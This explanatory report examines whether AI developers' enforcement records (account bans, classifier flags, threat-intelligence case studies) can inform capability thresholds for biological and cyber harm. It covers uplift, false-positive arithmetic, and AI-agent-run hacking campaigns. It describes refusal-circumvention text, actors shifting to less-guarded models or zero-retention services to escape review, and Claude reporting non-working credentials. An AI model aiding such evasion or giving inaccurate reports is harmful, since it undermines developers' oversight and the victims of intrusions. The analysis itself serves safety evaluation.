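# Translating trust-and-safety enforcement data into evidence about AI capability thresholds

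## How enforcement records differ from capability thresholds

Companies that build large AI models collect enforcement data when software or staff notice users breaking the rules. These data include violations, warnings, bans, appeals and investigation files. The companies also keep records of tests in which specialists judge whether a model could help someone cause mass death or comparable damage. These tests centre on the capability threshold, a level of model ability that a developer has said in advance would call for stronger protection. Both kinds of record concern dangerous use of the same models, but how far enforcement data can serve as evidence about capability thresholds depends on details that enforcement staff often have no reason to write down.

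### Policing the users

Trust-and-safety teams enforce a developer's usage policy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT, mainly for violence. Automated systems scan what users write and do, using classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories), blocklists and tools that recognise known files. A classifier hit is a message or conversation that one of these systems flags or blocks as a possible violation. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged material in context and dismisses it, escalates it or bans the user. Users can appeal, and a successful appeal reverses the action, according to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*.

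An enforcement record covers a message, an account or a violation, and the decision it records is about access. The ban reason is the policy clause under which the account was closed, and it may reveal nothing about the most dangerous thing the account was used for. A ban also doesn't establish how dangerous the person is. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI banned the suspect in the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, about eight months before the attack and did not refer the suspect to police.

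A few cases get a threat-intelligence investigation, in which an analyst reconstructs who was behind a set of accounts, what they did and what resulted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects such cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and describes the suspected actors, targets, tools and stolen data. These case descriptions are far more detailed than a ban entry, but Anthropic picked the most notable and novel activity it had found and warns that the cases are not typical misuse. To compare cases across teams or companies, analysts would also need a severity schema, which is a fixed set of fields and grades for recording how serious each case is.

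### Judging the models

Preparedness teams (OpenAI's term) evaluate models rather than customers. They start from a threat model, which is a written account of who might cause a given severe harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. They derive capability thresholds from the threat model and test new models against them. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to put safeguards in place to limit misuse, such as a blocking classifier, vetted access or account monitoring.

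Developers publish these arrangements as frontier safety frameworks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve contain safeguards for deployed models, nine contain capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The most common threat models are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk, and signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice are expected to set measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do.

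OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, with "alert thresholds" set to give warning before a model reaches those levels.

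According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic similarly began by pairing capability levels with required safeguards and promising to pause if it could not supply them. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the industry. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. A risk report is a developer's periodic published judgement of how much severe risk its models pose, given their capabilities and safeguards.

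Each threshold specifies a kind of person, and most also specify a point of comparison.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with catastrophic potential | No date given |
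| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new agent without one of the few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, level 1 (2025 wording, quoted by METR) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

OpenAI is changing these arrangements. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also now divides preparedness work by subject among senior staff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reported that the Financial Times described this as disbanding the team and that OpenAI disputes that account.

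### One case in both systems

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot why a bacterial culture keeps dying in a larger vessel. The question is dual use, meaning that the answer could serve both beneficial and harmful ends; a vaccine maker might ask it too. A classifier flags the message because the user named a dangerous pathogen earlier in the conversation. A reviewer finds that the user also pasted in text designed to defeat the model's refusals. OpenAI's usage policies, for example, prohibit both weapons development and attempts to circumvent safeguards. The reviewer bans the account for circumvention because that violation is easier to establish. The user appeals, claiming to be a graduate student, and a second reviewer upholds the ban.

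The file now contains an account number, dates, the detector's name, a ban reason and the appeal result. Anyone who later counts bans for biological weapons will miss this case.

Some months earlier, the developer's preparedness team had tested the same model before release. Suppose it followed OpenAI's procedure. The team used a version that almost never refuses, gave it the best tools available, and asked it questions about five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The model scored above a level set in advance as a sign that it might have reached the threshold. Staff reported the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group could decide that the model had crossed the threshold, decide that it had not, or ask for a deeper study. It asked for a study by outside biologists,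 then judged that the model had reached the High threshold. A second report described the planned safeguards, and company leadership approved the release.

One of those safeguards was the classifier that later flagged the question about the culture, so the threshold decision led to the detector, which led to the ban. The ban does much less to inform the threshold decision. OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they are failing, but a ban for attempted circumvention does not show whether the attempt worked, or whether the user could have grown the culture without the model.

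### Uplift, and what a count of cases contains

That last question is about uplift: how much more an actor can achieve with the model than with the best alternative available without it. For a given actor attempting a given harm, it can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

*uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)*

or as a ratio:

*uplift ratio = P(success with the model) ÷ P(success with the best alternative)*

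The difference between people's success rates with and without AI can rank cases differently from the ratio. If a novice's chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the difference is only 0.004 but the ratio is 5. If an expert's chance rises from 50% to 90%, the difference is 0.4 but the ratio is 1.8. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer a ratio in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. When the unaided score is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a flag that the model has made a harmful task possible for someone who could not do it before.

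Threat-intelligence staff use "uplift" in another sense. In its case studies, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Uplift in this sense is judged from a completed operation, whereas a threshold concerns what a whole class of actors could do, including those who have not tried yet.

Now compare the number that an enforcement team can report:

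*detected cases = attempts on the platform × share detected*

Neither probability appears in the count of enforcement cases. Four hundred detected cases could come from 500 attempts with 80% detected, or from 20,000 attempts with 2% detected. In either situation, the model might give the people asking no useful help or decisive help. Some of the 400 will also be innocent users whom the detector and the reviewer misread. The count could rise with uplift, because a very helpful model may attract more attempts, but it could equally rise with a better classifier, a larger user base or a week of news coverage.

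The number of attempts still matters for risk. Multiplying it by the uplift per attempt gives the expected number of additional successes if nobody interrupts the attempts. With an uplift of 0.001 per attempt, the 500 attempts would lead to an average of 0.5 additional successes, and the 20,000 attempts would lead to 20. Enforcement data can help estimate the number of attempts if someone can estimate the share detected, and evaluations can help estimate the uplift.

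If investigators recorded whether the user succeeded in every detected case, they could estimate the probability of success with the model. Bans would lower that estimate by cutting attempts short, and the absence of users skilled enough to avoid detection would distort it. Investigators would still have no estimate of the probability of success without the model. That requires a comparison group that works without it, which developers set up in uplift trials.

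### Four missing items

A judgement about a threshold needs four things that an enforcement record usually lacks.

Most threshold wordings start with the actor's prior skill. Help that turns a novice into a threat counts towards OpenAI's High threshold, but the same answer may not add to what a working microbiologist can already do. In the invented case, the only evidence of skill is the user's claim to be a graduate student, made in an appeal where the user had a reason to say so. The user's conduct is also a poor guide to skill, because some of the competence it shows comes from the model. Anthropic reports that, in hacking cases, technical sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation.

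An enforcement record also needs to show which step of the threat model the activity belongs to. A question about keeping a culture alive belongs to magnification, the third of OpenAI's five stages, but it is alarming only if the user has already completed acquisition. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can look harmless on its own and concerning as part of a longer pattern, so reviewers look at surrounding conversations, but they cannot see those on another company's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Each developer may therefore see only part of an operation and assign it to the wrong step.

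A classifier hit records a request or exchange that resembles a violation, but it may not show whether the model answered, whether the answer was correct, or whether the user could act on it. A blocked request and a detailed reply can therefore count equally in a total. This is easy to fix, at least in part, because a reviewer who opens the conversation can note in a sentence what the model supplied.

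The alternative available to the user is harder to establish, because it doesn't appear in any log. Vaccaro and colleagues list open documents, search engines and ordinary software among the things a determined user already has. Other AI models now belong on that list, which makes the thresholds ambiguous. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, measures it against the AI models of 2023. A model can therefore provide large uplift over these baselines but very little over a rival's model that anyone can use today. Google takes the capabilities of other publicly available models into account at a later stage, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

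A dispute over GPT-5 shows why these items matter. According to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI treated the model as high-risk for biology in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, while hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI suspended the accounts. Employees said that some of the answers were step-by-step guides a high-school biology student could follow. The number of requests does not show that the lower rating was wrong. The employees' remark is more serious evidence because it concerns the help given and the skill needed to use it. Even so, easy-to-follow instructions may be no better than what the same student could have found in 2021, and the summary does not make that comparison.

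### The opposite gap in evaluations

Evaluations make up for weaknesses in enforcement data because the tester knows the model version, chooses which step of the threat model to test, sees every answer and can recruit people of known skill. But the tester cannot observe demand. A paid participant plays the attacker, so the test assumes the motive, patience and willingness to risk prison. A high score shows that the help is available, but not how many people would try to use it.

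Many evaluations do not measure uplift either. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises end once the harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with conventional tools. Researchers also cannot ethically run the real task, so they have to use safer substitutes, and performance on a substitute may poorly predict performance on the real task. The thresholds are also somewhat vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

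Developers do make threshold decisions based on evaluations, and sometimes they have to. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra had not been released, so it had no public users whose bans could have informed the decision.

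### Whether to join the two records

The Astra decision is a good argument for keeping the records separate. A threshold is meant to prompt action before harm occurs, but enforcement data arrives afterwards. This difference follows almost by definition from OpenAI's framework, under which the company tracks a capability only if the severe outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools and without advanced AI. A record of past misuse will contain few examples of something nobody could previously do. In a footnote, OpenAI calls past deployment experience an important source on existing risks, and adds that net-new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

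Sceptics can also worry that a low count of cases looks reassuring next to a threshold. In the cases it published in September 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of illicit distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers. Effective safeguards would produce that result, but so would a lack of attempts or attempts that nobody detected.

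One reason to connect enforcement records with capability thresholds is that OpenAI regards any one-time test of a model as a lower bound on what people may get out of it in real use, because tools and techniques keep improving. If so, capabilities that the test missed would show up in real use, which enforcement staff monitor. Google already includes monitoring after release in its risk assessment where appropriate, and lists the "historical incidence and severity of related events" among its considerations when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

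Another reason, from AI Lab Watch, is that small-scale misuse will probably happen, and be noticed, before large-scale misuse does. This applies to models that a developer runs on its own servers and can withdraw, and it is more convincing for hacking than for biology. Hackers make many attempts of every size, and victims often notice. A biological attack might have no recognisable smaller predecessor, in which case early warning would have to come from failed or unfinished attempts. How far the attempt got and what help the model gave matter most in those cases.

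Enforcement data is most directly useful for evaluating safeguards. One argument that OpenAI's framework allows for deploying a model with High capability is that monitoring will stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. Enforcement teams have records of how long an account was active, what it obtained before it was stopped, and whether the same person came back. A developer can check the claim against these records without determining how much uplift the model provides.

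In judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the contents of a case matter far more than the number of similar cases. A thousand blocked requests for a pathogen recipe would barely change the assessment of whether a model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology. But one file would be a reason to reopen that assessment if it showed that a user with only basic training had failed to grow a culture using textbooks and search engines, then succeeded by following the model's advice.

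## What totals of banned accounts and flagged messages can show

The simplest enforcement data a developer can publish is the number of accounts it has banned. Anthropic releases this number every six months on its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its safety practices. The earliest count, from Anthropic (2025), was 1.1 million bans between July and December 2024, and the latest, from Anthropic (2026), is 11.4 million between January and June 2026.

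| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Account bans fell by 37% in the first half of 2025, even though Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, that May. They then doubled, and in early 2026 they rose almost eightfold. The total must therefore depend heavily on things other than the model's capability.

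### What the totals include

Anthropic can ban an account under any of four sets of rules. Its Usage Policy covers what people do with the model, such as developing weapons or running scams. The consumer and commercial terms of service are its contracts with customers. The Supported Region Policy excludes users in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, such as China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic (2025) named only the Usage Policy beside the total it published in August 2025. Anthropic (2026) added the other three beside the next total, published in January 2026. Anthropic did not explain in either report whether it had begun to count more kinds of ban or was describing the same count more fully, so part of the doubling during 2025 could come from a change of definition.

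The hub does not break the total down by rule, type of harm, model or country. It also omits the number of active accounts and the number of people behind the banned ones. A ban for chatting from an unsupported country would count the same as a ban for asking for help with a nerve agent, and Anthropic has used its region rule to close several accounts that had done worrying biological research. The company has graded 832 banned accounts individually for risk, but the half-yearly totals do not include grades. They also leave out cases where Anthropic warns, throttles or limits users instead of banning them, as its *Usage Policy* allows.

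OpenAI publishes no comparable total. Its *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 child-safety reports and several hundred government requests for user data for the first half of 2026, but no number of banned accounts. In its threat reports, OpenAI counts networks of accounts. It had disrupted more than 40 networks since 2024, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

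European law requires OpenAI and Anthropic to publish more detail about their users in the European Union. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes tables that sort its decisions by type of violation, method of detection and restriction applied. These tables count actions, so one piece of content can appear twice. OpenAI also files warnings under suspensions of service, so the total for suspensions would include people who never lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its Claude.ai service. Neither set of figures can substitute for a worldwide count of bans.

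### Why bans rise

The most ordinary reason for a rise in bans is more users. Anthropic doesn't publish user numbers alongside its bans, but its revenue gives a rough idea of growth. *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites figures from a securities filing that put revenue at $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and imply $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $16.3 billion for the first half of that year. If revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was between the figures for the quarters before and after it, revenue grew between 2.7 and 5.9 times from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while bans grew 7.9 times. More use could explain much of the increase, though revenue is a crude proxy because prices change and free accounts bring in nothing.

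Any count of accounts can mislead because banning a large customer adds no more to the total than banning a throwaway account that sent a single message. According to the same filing, customers whom Anthropic had identified as breaking its policies or commercial terms produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

Better detection also raises totals. Breaking a total down by detection method helps test whether this explains a rise, as Anthropic's child-safety figures show. In the first half of 2025, the company matched uploads against a database of known abuse images and reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. It then added classifiers, and the number rose to 5,005 in the next half-year. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports, though it was now counting reports rather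 than pieces of content. Of these, 12,614 came from matching and 2,018 from the classifier that looks for new images, so the classifier cannot have caused most of the latest rise. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on its bans.

A new rule or check can lead to bans for behaviour that was already happening. When Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can now require proof of identity. It bans accounts that fail to provide it, and may never learn what those accounts were used for.

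The largest distortion probably comes from account farms, which create accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies that were copying Claude's abilities. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. Faster enforcement against such a network raises the total number of bans even if the number of customers behind it stays the same.

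The number of accounts can also understate the number of people using them. Anthropic found that one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. It also found that hackers had used a victim's stolen API key (the credential that lets a customer's software reach the model) for about three weeks. In another case, it linked nine accounts to a small team writing software for armed drones, and eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

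### Why bans can stay flat while capability rises

A ban does not record how much the model helped. If 100 people are banned for seeking help with a weapon, the total rises by 100 whether the model was weak or strong.

A total this large might not show a real increase in dangerous projects. Anthropic rounds its latest figure, 11.4 million, to the nearest 100,000, so a thousand more accounts doing dangerous work might not change it.

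Stronger safeguards can also hold down the number of bans. Developers tend to put their tightest controls on their most capable models, and may offer some of them only to selected customers. A classifier may block a request without the developer banning the account. Some users switch to a model that is easier to misuse. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Bans linked to the newest model could then fall because it is more capable and therefore better guarded.

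### When almost every flag is false

Totals of classifier hits can also consist mostly of false positives when dangerous accounts are rare. Suppose that one account in a million belongs to a dangerous project, and that a detector flags 99% of dangerous accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Among a million accounts, it will almost certainly flag the dangerous one, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

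The general formula is:

*share of flags that are correct = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the share of accounts that are dangerous, *d* is the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of harmless accounts that it flags. Catching every dangerous account would barely increase the share of flags that are correct, because *d* would rise only from 0.99 to 1. Cutting *f* tenfold, to 0.01%, would make about one flag in a hundred correct.

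The total number of flags therefore mostly measures the detector's mistakes. If a new model attracted ten times as many dangerous projects, flags per million accounts would rise from about 1,001 to 1,010, an increase of less than 1%. Loosening the detector slightly, so that its false-flag rate rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, would add 100 flags per million accounts.

Counting flagged messages instead of accounts makes false flags a bigger problem for heavy users. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. Anthropic can also run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each looking for a particular type of harm and adding its own errors.

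Human review can remove most of the false flags, but it is slow. At ten minutes per flag, the reviewers in this example would spend about 167 hours for every dangerous project among the flags. If they recognised 90% of the dangerous cases and wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless ones, they would confirm about 20 false cases for every 0.9 true ones, so roughly one confirmed case in 23 would be real. For most confirmed cases to be real, they could wrongly confirm no more than about one harmless case in 1,100, which is a demanding standard for dual-use biology.

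Review also makes the label on each case more accurate. OpenAI's European report notes that reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one a user reported, or none at all. The company acts on what the reviewer finds, but its table of user reports keeps the original allegation, so a count of weapons cases from that table would include reports that reviewers had reclassified or rejected.

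Appeals offer a second, weaker check on mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.4% of the total. If the people who never appealed had been banned wrongly as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistaken. The real figure is probably much lower, since innocent customers have much more reason to appeal than account farms do. Still, the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled from the previous half-year, so some of the extra bans may have been errors.

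### What one developer cannot observe

Everything above concerns a single company's service, but an operation may use services from several companies, each of which then has only part of the record. For example, a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude to play the fake daters, another company's small model to suggest replies for its paid workers, and an image model to make the pictures.

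When people run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own computers, no provider has a log of the work. Anthropic describes a military researcher in China who used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences while also running a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic had the researcher's conversations with Claude, but would have had no record of the work if the researcher had used only the private model.

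Other traffic leaves no text to review, because some business customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store prompts or answers. A classifier may still block a message as it arrives, but an analyst who becomes suspicious later cannot go back to the conversation. One reseller used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. It also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude's provider records a refusal at best, and cannot learn whether the other model answered.

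These gaps may widen if hackers leave provider-hosted models. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that they probably will if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks do not need the best models. Bans could then fall while attacks rise. However, attackers who need an ability that only closed models have would be slower to leave, and they matter most to a threshold defined by what the new model adds. Provider logs may therefore remain informative about uplift from the best models even as they become a poor guide to how much AI-assisted crime there is.

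### Measuring attempts and model releases

A count is most useful for estimating the volume of attempts, provided that it covers a narrow kind of activity and counts projects rather than accounts. For example, Anthropic reviewed a month of use that it had linked to institutions of hostile states and counted about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian work. Because this count has a defined population, period and unit, and analysts had looked at what the work was, it is far closer to something a preparedness team could use than a total of 11.4 million bans.

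A developer can estimate the share of projects it detects by planting test conversations and counting how many the classifier catches, or by comparing two separate ways of finding cases. Suppose a classifier finds 60 projects, tips from other companies identify 40, and 20 are on both lists. The classifier found half of the projects known from tips, so if it also finds half of all projects, there are about 120. The true number is probably higher, because people who hide well from the classifier are also less likely to attract a tip.

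Counts can also show how use changes after a model release. When Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This was quick evidence that a demanding user expected more from the new model, though in general abilities such as coding rather than in the ability to cause severe harm.

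A preparedness team could look for a similar shift in requests about growing pathogens. It would need to run the same detector, under the same rules, on samples from before and after the new model's release, and divide the counts by the number of active users. An older model that stayed available would serve as a comparison. If confirmed projects rose from 2 to 6 per million users on the new model but stayed near 2 on the old one, a news story or general growth would be a less likely explanation. The rise would be a good reason to repeat the biological evaluations with the kinds of request that users were making, although it would not show that anyone had succeeded. Anthropic's public totals cannot support this comparison, because they combine all models and cover six months at a time.

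## AI-run hacking campaigns and the cyber thresholds of three companies

A threat-intelligence investigation can record much that a ban total leaves out, including what the actor wanted, how much of the work the model did and what the actor stole, because the analyst has read the conversations. Anthropic has published several such accounts of hacking since 2025, with figures for targets, speed and the division of work between people and AI. These accounts come much closer than a ban total to being evidence about a capability threshold, but they lack a comparison that most cyber thresholds depend on.

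### What the hackers did

In an August 2025 report, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The Day After AI's *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (2025) lists coding, data analysis and writing among the tasks that Claude automated for the criminals in that report. One person did work that would normally occupy a team. Anthropic called this criminal sophisticated, and its account does not establish what the person could do before using Claude, so the case does not show that AI made a novice dangerous.

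That November, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. It used AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic later gave the campaign the maximum score on its risk scale for banned accounts.

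The September 2026 report describes more cases, including that of GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage actor. Its activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the actor's plans and operations, mostly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The actor copied mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI agents ran much of the operation, including malware maintenance.

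Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. In one theft, they took about 34 hours to steal more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens belonging to over 40 companies, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

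| Campaign | Targets | Pace | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state-linked espionage | About 30 organisations, a few of them breached | Thousands of requests, often several per second | Made four to six important decisions per campaign |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations | No overall figure | Chose each target and adjusted the automated routines |
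| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | More than 40 companies in one theft; about 200 customers of one software provider | About three hours to full control in one case, 34 hours for the token theft | Set general goals |
| GTG-10007, espionage by a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | More than a dozen possible unknown software flaws found in one month | Built the tools, read the results and carried out some intrusions |
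| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations and other entities, at least 14 of them breached | About a month | Directed a set of agents |

The target counts measure different things. Only the hacktivist's case includes both the number of targets and the number breached, for a success rate of one in three or slightly higher. The count of more than 20 for GTG-20006 includes organisations the actor had only planned to attack as well as those it stole from.

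The AI's share of the work is also hard to interpret. If AI took over 80% of an operator's work and the rest took as long as before, the operator could run five campaigns in the time of one, or ten if the AI took over 90%. However, the share in GTG-1002 describes what the AI did, which may include steps a person would have skipped, so it does not convert directly into labour saved. It also does not measure damage. Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm are separate, and that people directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions it found.

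### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it attaches no units or grades to them. One way to make them more precise is to break the harm into factors:

*harm per month = attempts per month × P(success) × damage per success*

Speed and scale mostly increase the number of attempts. Depth (how far into a victim's systems the attacker gets and how much they can do there) increases the chance of success or the damage. Multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success gives a simple estimate of expected harm, and risk modellers use more detailed versions of this calculation.

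The hacktivist breached 14 of 42 targets in about a month. If the same person could have attacked only six targets in that time without AI, with the same success rate, they would have breached two, so AI would have added 12 breaches. Yet uplift calculated as the difference in the chance of success per attempt would be zero. This matters more for hacking than for biological weapons, because a hacker can easily repeat an attack and do a great deal of damage through many ordinary successes.

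Suppose instead that the person could have attacked all 42 targets without AI but would have breached only two. AI again added 12 breaches, this time by raising the chance of success from about 5% to 33%. Both scenarios might count toward a threshold for automation, but only the second, in which AI added skill rather than scale, would count toward a threshold for defeating strong defences. The case study gives only the result with AI, so nobody outside the investigation can tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

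Anthropic compares its hacking cases with a world without AI, but only in general terms. It says that a year earlier, campaigns like these "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge", and that the actors processed more stolen data than any individual could have handled manually. These judgements are plausible and come from people who read the logs. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how many targets a given actor would have reached without AI, how long the work would have taken or whether the actor would have failed.

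Comparing one person with a team also hides differences between actors. A lone hacktivist probably couldn't have hired the team, so AI may have made the campaign possible. Midnight Blizzard had skilled staff long before it had language models. The US government blames it for the 2020 SolarWinds breach, which reached several federal agencies. AI may mainly save such a group labour or let it pursue less important targets.

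The other missing comparison is with rival models. Several actors used PentAGI, a publicly available system for running hacking agents, or tools derived from it. If these tools worked equally well with another company's model, Claude's contribution would be small, even if AI as a whole had transformed the operation.

Investigators could fill some of these gaps. ShinyHunters and Midnight Blizzard both have long public records, so investigators could compare the time between break-in and data theft before and after each group adopted AI. A ban is also a rough experiment. If a group loses access to Claude and victims report attacks at the same pace a month later, the group has probably found an adequate substitute. Anthropic would need help from victims and security companies because its own logs don't show what the group does after the ban.

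### The thresholds a case could inform

OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, comes closest to addressing speed and scale. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up hacking. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

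If the ShinyHunters affiliates had used an OpenAI model, their case would be relevant to the first route. AI agents did nearly all the work in the theft of sign-in tokens, and the operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. It is unclear how well the victims were defended. According to Anthropic, the attacks it studied used familiar openings such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, which suggests that many targets were poorly defended. The case would be much more useful to a preparedness team if it included a short description of each victim's defences and a list of the targets that the attackers failed to breach.

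GTG-10007 is relevant to the second route. Its agents searched for flaws in security products while the operators were away, and the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in its own laboratory. The operators weren't beginners, since two were studying computing and one of those had interned at a security company. Their training matters less here than it would in a biological case, because OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity doesn't require the user to be a beginner.

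OpenAI's Critical level is much higher. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. None of the 2026 cases shows either ability. Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique, although the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw.

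Google sets one Critical Capability Level for hacking. A model reaches it if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe ...". The definition doesn't specify a type of actor, so help to either a novice or a state counts. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a rival's equally good model doesn't reduce it at this stage.

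Enforcement cases are hard to compare with thresholds for severe harm. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-speaking group called GTG-50020 stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. If 40,000 victims each paid $2.5 million, the total would be $100 billion, less than the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Payments understate the total damage, and a single successful attack on a power grid could cause far more. Still, the record of one extortion campaign can provide evidence about only a small part of what a severe-harm threshold covers.

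In April 2026, Google added a lower type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks of significant but not severe harm. These levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not hacking. A wave of AI-run data thefts could therefore cause significant harm without matching any level in Google's framework.

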